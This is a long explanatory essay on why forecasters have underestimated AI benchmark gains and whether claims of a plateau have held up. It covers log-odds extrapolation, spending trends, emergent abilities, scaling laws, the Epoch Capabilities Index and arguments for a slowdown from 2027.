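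The written explanations are less impressive. Besides those who ignored the trend on Cybench, some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest average the benchmark allows. Others said they were extending past trends but reached different answers, and Epoch AI could not always tell what data they had used. The FrontierMath results suggest that seeing o3 mattered more than method, because its announcement moved the median forecast from far too low to slightly too high.

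The more optimistic respondents did not score better, which suggests that optimism was not the main reason for the good results. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but its average accuracy score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

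This comparison can't rule out optimism, because even the respondents with later dates were optimists by most standards. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, earlier than the AI Impacts median. Optimism helped AI Futures Project staff do well on Cybench, where progress was fast, but it hurt one of them on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench, where they forecast too much progress.

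Comparing the survey with LEAP gives more support to the optimism explanation. The AI Digest respondents forecast 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Months later, with more evidence, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of LEAP. He says he was cautious because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it, but the faster trend continued.

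A forecaster who expected the faster trend to continue in 2025 would have looked skilful, but would have been wrong if progress had returned to its earlier pace. One year of results can't show whether such a forecaster judged the trend well or just tends to expect rapid progress. The respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low, which suggests that they weren't especially good at extending trends.

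The AI Futures Project suggested that a naive reading of the accurate benchmark forecasts puts AI on course to reach human level in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the results aren't evidence for 2030 over those later dates. People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about how much they matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away.

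AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with a deadline of 25 January. If progress is rapid again, both optimists and people who are good at extending trends would again score well, so a year in which progress slowed would be a better test.

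## Why do careful forecasters underestimate benchmark gains?

The superforecasters of 2022 had months to revise their forecasts and still guessed too low on MATH, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the misses. Careful forecasters relied on the same misleading methods and assumptions, some of which are easy to correct.

### Adding points on the wrong scale

Forecasters underestimate benchmark gains partly because they extend early progress in a straight line, while scores usually follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 12% in a year. A forecaster who adds seven points a year predicts 33% three years later, which will be far too low if the score reaches the steep middle of the curve by then.

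Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), turn an S-curve of this kind into a straight line:

- 5% becomes ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94
- 12% becomes ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.99, so the yearly step is 0.95
- three more steps give −1.99 + 3 × 0.95 = 0.86
- converting back, 1/(1 + e^−0.86) = 70%

The same calculation can be done with odds, which grow by a factor of about 2.6 each year and so rise from 0.14 to 2.4 in three years. Odds of 2.4 to 1 are equivalent to a probability of 70%.

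Equal steps in log-odds are a reasonable guess because of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In that formula the log-odds of a score equal s(C − D), so if capability C rises by the same amount each year, the log-odds do too. Todd names this as one of his own two mistakes. He had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. (In log-odds the equivalent step from 10% ends at about 18%.)

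If some questions are flawed, no model can reach 100%, and the method fails for scores near the ceiling. A forecaster who knows the ceiling c can use ln(p/(c − p)) instead. The table continues the same example.

| Years after the 12% score | Adding seven points a year | Equal steps in log-odds | Equal steps with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% | 46% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% | 66% |
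| 4 | 40% | 86% | 79% |
| 5 | 47% | 94% | 85% |

The ceiling has little effect for the first three years and a large one later, but it is hard to know in advance. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, while the June 2026 update of FrontierMath corrected errors in 42% of its problems.

Low scores also make these forecasts less reliable. On a benchmark of 100 problems, a score of 5% means five correct answers. With four correct answers in the first year, the same method would have predicted 83% instead of 70%, and with six it would have predicted 57%. The method can't use a score of zero, which has no finite log-odds. Guessing also inflates low scores on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, a score of 30% is closer to 7% after correcting for guessing.

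Extrapolating in log-odds also doesn't help just after a jump. Minerva raised the MATH record to 50.3%, up from 6.9% just 15 months earlier. A straight line through those two scores gave 85% for the following June, and equal steps in log-odds gave 89%. The actual score was 69.6%.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether one gain was "bigger" than another. He is probably right, but someone forecasting a benchmark score only needs a scale on which past progress on that benchmark was steady, and log-odds are a better first guess than percentage points.

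The choice of curve also matters for the time horizon, because two curves can both pass close to the existing points and give very different forecasts for next year. METR's trend line is exponential, but *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and finds recent models on its nearly straight middle part. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizon rather than its logarithm, so the few longest horizons largely determine it. There were also too few models to hold any back as a test.

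### Expecting spending to stall

Training a better model usually takes more computing, so anyone who forecasts benchmark scores is also forecasting spending, even if they don't say so. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is $490 million. By that estimate, spending reached about three to five times the forecast five years early.

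The forecast was low even for the time. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, and one estimate puts its training cost at $50 million. Participants did not know that figure, but measured from it, their forecasts would imply growth of only 9% to 17% a year. Epoch AI later found that the cost of hardware and energy for the leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

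Participants who argued for low figures said that companies were cutting costs, that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models, and that a shortage of text would keep models small. Those who cited cheaper computing overlooked that it also makes bigger models a better investment. If a dollar buys twice as much training, a company may well spend more in total.

Extending the trend would have been much more accurate than the tournament's forecast, though slightly too high. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026 and finds that the highest cost of a run had grown about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly doubling every year. If the doubling continued from Grok 4, the most expensive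 run of 2030 would cost about $16 billion, around a hundred times the tournament's forecast. Fortune (2024) reported an Epoch AI projection of $140 billion for hardware alone, which Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI called "a naive extrapolation". All these figures are estimates, because companies rarely publish what they spend.

Forecasters' low expectations about spending are consistent with their low benchmark forecasts, but nobody has shown that one caused the other. Those expectations can't be the main cause of the most famous miss, on the MATH benchmark, because Minerva's gain there came largely from new methods.

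### New methods

The MATH paper reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. According to Planned Obsolescence, which quotes the passage, this implied a long wait. The paper was right that better algorithms were needed, but they arrived within about a year and a half, and anyone who had read the warning as a forecast of slow progress was badly wrong.

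One of the new methods was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) shows why earlier results gave so little warning of it. Writing out the steps beat answering directly only in models trained with more than about 10^23 FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. The paper reports a similar threshold for taking the most common of many answers, which Minerva also did. A researcher who tried either method on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

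Reasoning models then learned in training to do what users had been asking for in prompts. OpenAI's o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release, when forecasters had almost no trend to extend. After that jump, some forecasts were too high. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but the result was 40.7%. The analyst still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, since about three-quarters of the problems are at graduate level or below. A new method can bring a large gain once, and a forecaster who treats that gain as a yearly rate will guess too high.

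Agent software, which lets a model use tools, changes scores without changing the model itself. A post by Jacob Hilton treats a long task as a chain of short ones that must all succeed, an approach he credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. With 20 steps and a 90% chance of success at each, the whole task succeeds 12% of the time. That rises to 36% with a 95% chance per step and 82% with a 99% chance. Software that lets a model run its code, read the error message and try again can raise the success rate per step, and a small increase there has a large effect on the final score.

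Agent software can also work around a model's weakness. Some AI Digest respondents gave low forecasts for OSWorld, the test of simple computer use, because they thought it required a model to understand images of the screen. Epoch AI points out that an agent can do much of the test without using the graphical interface, though few people probably knew this at the time.

Forecasters usually can't name the next method, but they can allow for one by extrapolating from a trend measured over many years, which includes the effects of several past inventions. A trend fitted to one family of models leaves those effects out.

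### Expecting the old trend to return, and deferring to others

Many forecasters have good reason to distrust a sudden speed-up. In the 2022 tournament, simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the existing trend did as well as individual participants. People with a strong record in such tournaments have learned to expect a return to normal, and that habit probably led them to underestimate gains on AI benchmarks.

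Todd's second mistake was of this kind. He forecast halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and he says he also gave too little weight to the chance of a further speed-up. Taking the midpoint is a sensible way to choose a single number, but it hides how uncertain the forecaster is. If the slow trend leads to 30% and the fast one to 70%, then 50% matches neither trend, and a 90% interval that reflects the uncertainty has to contain both 30% and 70%.

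Discussion can make forecasts worse. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post found that experts in the tournament started with much higher forecasts of training costs than superforecasters did. After the two groups talked, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Another reader saw this as groupthink and suspected that people in forecasting tournaments learn to defer to superforecasters because superforecasters are usually right.

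These are readers' impressions, and moving towards other people's estimates generally improves accuracy. It also helped on MATH, where superforecasters raised their very low forecasts in later stages. The difference may be that a published result, Minerva's 50%, could settle the argument about MATH. No such figure existed for GPT-4's cost because OpenAI had not yet announced the model.

### Why developers can be surprised by their own models

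The companies that train the models have the cost figures, data and test results, yet they too have trouble predicting what a new model will do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can predict a model's general performance very well, but often predict its performance on a particular task badly.

General performance here means the loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. As developers increase the computing, the data and the size of the model together, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. OpenAI used this form for GPT-4:

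L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the computing used in training, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent b is negative. If it were −0.05, each tenfold increase in computing would cut the removable part of the loss by 11%. Researchers can fit a, b and c to small runs and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, think this predictability encouraged companies to invest in larger models.

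Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the model's average performance barely moves. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, which is close to guessing, and the 280-billion version scored 60%.

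Forecasters also can't extend a trend for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models to recommend products and were surprised to find that larger models increasingly worked as simple recommendation systems, with very little training data for the task.

### Are the jumps real?

Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. They gathered dozens of examples, and *Emergence* (2025) counts 137 in their appendix. In one case, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers wrongly suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test with a similar design and about eight times the training compute.

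Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps usually come from the researcher's choice of metric. Most benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^4. GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to a fairly steady improvement in the share of correct digits, from 32% to 53% to 95%. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave partial credit for addition, they found gradual and predictable gains. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that larger models perform better but that there is no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

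The percentage scale also exaggerates the jump. GPT-3's second rise, from 8% to 80%, was about ten times as large as the first in percentage points but less than twice as large in log-odds.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise sharply, and they saw similar jumps on classification tasks, which don't allow partial credit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to their dependence on the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a 30% probability is marked correct if no other option exceeds 25%, and wrong if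 one of them reaches 35%. The probability of the right answer can therefore rise smoothly while the score moves erratically.

A few abrupt changes may be real under any metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. A pass mark can't have caused these jumps, because continuous measures don't have one. But the models were small, and word length is very different from a benchmark score.

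The dispute matters less to forecasters than it seems. Even if every jump disappears when answers get partial credit, forecasters in tournaments still have to predict the percentage of correct answers, and people who use a model for sums want the whole sum right. The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues is useful in practice because forecasters who can see per-digit accuracy, or another measure that moves early, get a warning that the headline score does not give.

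### Predicting task scores in advance

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance based on smaller models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, from models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power.

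OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the model's success rate on each problem, rather than using percentages, and fitted a curve in which that average approaches zero as computing grows. If the average goes from −1 to −0.5, for example, a typical success rate goes from 37% to 61%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It reports very accurate predictions for the group it shows and nearly as good ones for the rest, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

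OpenAI got these results partly by leaving out problems on which it could not predict performance. It dropped the 15 hardest problems, and its method only works on problems that every model, however small, solves at least occasionally. Forecasting contests tend to ask about problems that some models never solve. OpenAI also says that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had got worse at the Hindsight Neglect task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

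Later work suggests that HumanEval was a favourable case. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. For example, one commonsense test gave a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. These were mostly single tasks, though, and averages over many tasks are usually steadier. Much of the data also came from small models, which can hide a real trend.

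Researchers have found ways to detect progress that ordinary tests miss on tasks where small models score almost nothing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PassUntil, a metric that picks up very small gains by letting a model attempt a problem until it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 1,000 both appear to score zero on an ordinary test, though the second succeeds ten times as often.

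van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the models help instead. They show a model part of a worked solution, or hide a share of its words, and vary how much it can see. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one family of models scored close to zero until training reached 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that computing scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted one curve to model size and amount of help together, and read off the score for a large model with no help.

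The main test used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute. In this test, the help came from a second, stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced each word. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

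This comes closest to a controlled demonstration of the underestimate forecasters keep making. When early scores are near zero, a standard curve fitted to them can give predictions that are far too low, even when researchers have complete data. But these researchers already had the large model's score, whereas OpenAI made its forecast in advance. The researchers also predicted scores for larger models trained in the same way as the small ones, and a new training method would make their curve as unreliable as any other.

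### Do companies train for the test?

A different explanation is that forecasters judged general progress roughly correctly, but AI companies then worked to raise scores on the benchmarks in the forecasts. Forecasting contests use well-known benchmarks, which are also the ones companies want to do well on. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people in the industry have the job of raising scores on it.

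Training data can have a similar effect. OpenAI included some of GSM8K's practice problems in GPT-4's pretraining, and GPT-4 scored 92.0%, compared with 57.1% for GPT-3.5. Those problems are meant for training, and OpenAI disclosed that it used them, but we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the 35-point gain came from practice. OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, had accidentally been included in the training data, and left those results out.

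Progress on the coding benchmark WeirdML did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. This is more direct evidence for this explanation, because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's.

The AI Digest survey is evidence against the idea that unexpected training for the test caused the underestimates. If it had, the largest underestimates should have been on the benchmarks that companies advertise most. But scores on SWE-bench Verified were below the forecast, and the largest underestimate was on Cybench, where respondents had expected companies to avoid publicising high scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents had already allowed for companies' efforts on SWE-bench Verified, and skills that companies train for ordinary programming may carry over to hacking.

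Practice on known answers can't explain AI proofs of open problems, since those problems had no known answers. If the mathematical results of autumn 2026 survive checking, at least some of the unexpected progress in mathematics was real. Computers can also check mathematical work, so companies can train for it directly without using a benchmark's questions.

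## Have claims of a coming plateau held up?

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, and some critics went further, predicting that it would soon stop or slow sharply. People have made such plateau claims since before ChatGPT existed. The best-known ones poorly predicted the year that followed, although several critics were right about narrower points.

### What would count as a plateau

People can check a plateau claim only if it includes a measure, a date and a size. "AI is hitting a wall" has none of these. A checkable claim would be "The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by less than eight points in 2027." The record has recently risen by 15 to 20 points a year, so this claim describes progress at about half that pace or less.

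Claims of "diminishing returns" are especially hard to check, because returns to computing have always diminished. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing costs ten times as much as the one before and lowers the loss by less. Models improved steadily anyway because companies kept using much more computing. Someone who says returns are diminishing is right, but they haven't predicted a plateau unless they also expect companies to stop scaling up.

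Critics who talk of a wall may also mean different things. Some mean that larger pretraining runs now improve models less than they used to. Others mean that overall capability will stall, whatever methods companies try. Still others think that language models can never reach human level, however well they do on tests. The Epoch index can test only the claim about overall capability. Models can set records on it through better reinforcement learning even if larger pretraining runs add little, and a critic who thinks language models can never reach human level can accept every one of those records.

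### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall." He argued that scaling laws were only observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might stop holding. Models were getting steadily better at predicting text, but he distinguished this from understanding it. He also cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 made little progress on truthfulness. He proposed combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Despite the title, he wrote only that the field might already be close to diminishing returns, and he gave no date by which progress would slow.

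The title was badly wrong as a forecast for the next twelve months. Minerva's jump on MATH came that June, and GPT-4 raised the MMLU record from 75.2% to 86.4% in March 2023. GPT-4 also took far more computing to train than GPT-3, so its scores are evidence against the narrower claim that scaling had run out.

Marcus's claims about reliability held up better, since ChatGPT still made things up when it was released in November 2022. People who expected size alone to be enough were also wrong, because Minerva's gain came largely from new methods, although some of those methods worked only on large models. Many current systems also somewhat resemble the hybrids Marcus wanted. When an agent runs its own code, or a model writes a proof in Lean, a program that follows strict rules checks the network's work.

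### The disappointing training runs of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. The next month he told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

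Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and he did not expect AI in general to plateau. In the same talk he listed possible successors to pretraining, including agents, artificially generated data and longer reasoning, and went on to discuss superintelligence.

The sceptics were right about the training runs themselves. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it did worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. But OpenAI had already announced o3, a week after Sutskever's talk, and it raised the FrontierMath record more than tenfold. Companies had spent little on reinforcement learning for reasoning until then, so they could increase that spending many times over without making their total budgets much larger.

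When reporters described a slowdown, overall progress may already have been speeding up for most of a year. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend on its index to early 2024. If that date is right, reasoning models can't fully explain the change, because it began before OpenAI released any.

Pretraining may still have been producing large gains after it was said to have stopped. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cost about five times as much to use as the company's previous best model, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. If so, a much bigger model brought a large improvement more than a year after the supposed end of pretraining. But price is weak evidence of size, since a company can also charge more when demand is high.

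### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that the model made only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor and that many users found it worse to talk to. The launch revived talk of a plateau and a financial bubble. Some confidence returned in November, when Google launched Gemini 3.

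Part of the disappointment came from the name GPT-5. People expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several stronger models in between, and users had got used to them. If capability rises by 16 points a year on the Epoch index, a company that releases a model every four months improves by about five points each time, while one that waits two and a half years improves by 40. Only the second company's launch looks like a breakthrough, even though both companies improve at the same rate.

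Yoshua Bengio's comments in the months after the launch show how easily a careful statement can become a plateau claim. In a Guardian interview quoted by Landymore, he said there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" because of an unforeseen difficulty. He also called a stall "an unlikely scenario" and said that continued progress was more likely. The headline included only the warning. If Bengio had put the chance of a stall within a year at 20%, he would have received a Brier score of 0.04, which is very good, because progress continued.

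Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, believes that language models are the wrong design and that advanced AI will need "world models", which learn from data about the physical world as well as from text. Record test scores can't refute this, and some of the evidence fits it. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that robots succeed about 89% of the time in simulations but only 12% of the time in real homes. The same models that win gold medals in mathematics read an ordinary clock correctly only about half the time. However, LeCun's claim is about what such systems can ever do, and these weaknesses may be temporary. MATH problems also looked far out of reach in 2021.

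### The Epoch index since GPT-5

The index scores below show clearly whether AI progress plateaued in the year after GPT-5. They come from Epoch AI, except the one for Claude Mythos Preview, which is an outside estimate that Todd thinks may be slightly too high.

| Model | Date | Score | Pace since the model above, in points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 18 |
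| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 161 | about 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | about 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | about 40 |

From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the top score rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year. That is at least as fast as before GPT-5, so people who expected its launch to mark the start of a plateau were wrong. By Todd's count, growth in the leading AI companies' combined revenue has also sped up, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026.

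The last column also shows how easy it is to see a plateau that isn't there. In September 2026 the pace seemed to have dropped by a third since the spring, but two months later one model more than made up the difference. Scores rise in steps, so a few months without a record, or a single large jump, is weak evidence of a change in pace.

People who announce a speed-up should meet the same standard, and Todd came close in spring 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Mythos Preview had made about six months of progress in two months. Todd calculated that, if this was right, the model's 80% time horizon should be around six hours, and he said that result was one to watch. METR's figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had already thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely than a lasting acceleration.

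### Testing rival curves

A table of records can't show whether a trend has changed or only fluctuated. Epoch AI tested this more carefully in its April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated. It compared how well eight curves fit data from 2023 onward. The slowest was a straight line, which represents constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

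They judged each curve by how well it predicted data that they had held back:

1. For the Epoch index, they first fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024.
2. They used each curve to predict the scores of later models and measured the errors.
3. They added one more observation, fitted the curves again and made new predictions.
4. They repeated this through the rest of the data and compared the average errors over the six months after each cut-off.

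This test is harder to pass than a test of which curve best fits all the points, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data. The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only the main releases from three companies. They then checked whether leaving out single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, changed which curve did best.

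Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions on the Epoch index, the time horizon and the index of mathematics tests. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose faster. A forecaster who expected the earlier trend to flatten would have done even worse than one who extended it.

The study is weaker as a guide to the future. Five of the eight curves could not bend downwards, because Epoch AI was looking for acceleration. The other three could have shown a slowdown, most directly the line with a single break, but Epoch AI did not try any curve that levels off. Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted nearly as well as the two lines. Their forecasts differ little from those of the lines over six months but a great deal over three years, so the study doesn't show how fast progress will be in 2028. Nobody could have drawn a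 separate line for reasoning models before companies had built some.

The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have trained hardest. Epoch AI says that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers. On its fourth measure, the coding benchmark WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, but the researchers had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change of pace. Even if the straight line is correct, it shows steady improvement and doesn't support a claim that progress has stalled.

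### The warnings of 2026

Two 2026 assessments from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI seem to contradict each other. The first was the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field. Mint sums up its finding in April as "AI isn't plateauing", and says that progress was accelerating. The second, in November, was a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Constantin (2026) covered it under the title *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

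The AI100 panel makes a narrower claim than that headline. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. The first is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving frontier research towards reasoning and longer computation at the time of use. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that new high-quality data is running short and that computing for the largest models costs too much. The panel also expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

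So the panel expects companies to change their methods but doesn't forecast a stall. Its last conclusion is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, also planned to give a talk at Stanford that month. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he would ask why insiders had underestimated how far companies could scale the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

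The two Stanford assessments are compatible, because the AI Index mostly reports results and the AI100 panel was describing how companies get them. But the panel gave no dates or amounts for its conclusions about scaling, and one of them looks doubtful for now. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Computing may well cost too much for universities and smaller companies, but the leading companies were still rapidly increasing their spending on it.

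The test results may be unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions on widely used tests, from 2% of one mathematics test to 42% of GSM8K, and research suggesting that companies partly tune models to a popular leaderboard. Invalid questions usually lower scores, so they are a poor explanation for rising records. Tuning is a better explanation because it could inflate the index, but it would have to increase every year to hide a plateau, and it can't explain why customers kept paying more.

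### The case for a slowdown from 2027

The best arguments for a slowdown concern resources that companies can't keep multiplying, most obviously money. If Anthropic's spending on computing, now about $40 billion a year, quadrupled twice more, it would reach $640 billion a year in late 2028. That is more than the whole oil and gas industry spends, which is about $600 billion a year according to the analyst Benedict Evans, whom Landymore quotes using the comparison to defend current AI investment.

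The supply of chips is another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Companies whose use of computing grows faster than this have to take a rising share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely.

Companies have also been increasing the computing in each training run partly by making runs longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing used to train leading models grows 4.8-fold a year, but only 3.2-fold for runs of a fixed length (90% interval 2.3 to 4.3, based on 19 models). Runs can't keep getting longer, because a model that trains for several years will be out of date when it is finished. Once runs stop getting longer, a tenfold increase in computing would take two years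 instead of about 18 months.

Larger data centres take longer to build. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips to an existing cluster, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as the usual time for a new data centre and up to three for a very large one. Suppose a company wants to see the results from each cluster before it orders one three times as large. Its computing power would grow ninefold a year with a six-month wait, but only 1.7-fold with a two-year wait. The usual times aren't fixed, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Companies can also order the next cluster before they have seen results from the last one, though this makes each order riskier.

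Colossus needed about 300 megawatts of power, and companies have since planned sites of one to five gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* treats electricity as one of the main constraints on training. Its estimates assume that AI companies could secure only 10% to 40% of the available data-centre power and chips for a single training run spread over many sites. According to the study, continued growth also depends on whether companies will invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

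The oldest of these arguments is that training text is in short supply. Companies can train on the same text several times, but a model learns less each time. One participant in the discussion of *Slowdown after 2028* argues that even new text may repeat what a model has already learned. For example, descriptions of 10,000 different churches give a model the same exercise in analysing what a building is for 10,000 times. If so, there is less useful text than a word count suggests. The reply in the same discussion is that ordinary scaling laws already include this effect, since they come from real, repetitive text, and models improved anyway.

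Reinforcement learning helped companies work around the shortage of text, but much of its early growth could happen only once. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Raising the 1 to 10 increases the total by only 9%. Going from 10 to 100 nearly doubles the total, and going from 100 to 1,000 makes it five and a half times as large. Once companies use as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, they can expand reinforcement learning only as fast as their total computing.

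The philosopher Toby Ord adds an argument about running costs. He thinks much of the recent improvement came from letting models reason for longer about each question. A company pays for training once, but long reasoning has to be paid for with every answer. If each further gain takes ten times as much reasoning, a task that costs $1 now would cost $10 after one gain and $100 after two. Cheaper computing offsets this only slowly. Todd estimates that the price of computing usually falls by about 30% a year, so a tenfold fall takes six and a half years. In early 2026, the price rose by 30% in four months.

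The cost of running AI agents still has some room to rise, however. Todd estimates that an agent can do an hour's worth of human programming for about $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. The cost could rise tenfold two more times before the agent was as expensive as the programmer. Customers might pay far more for results that no person can produce, such as a proof of an open problem.

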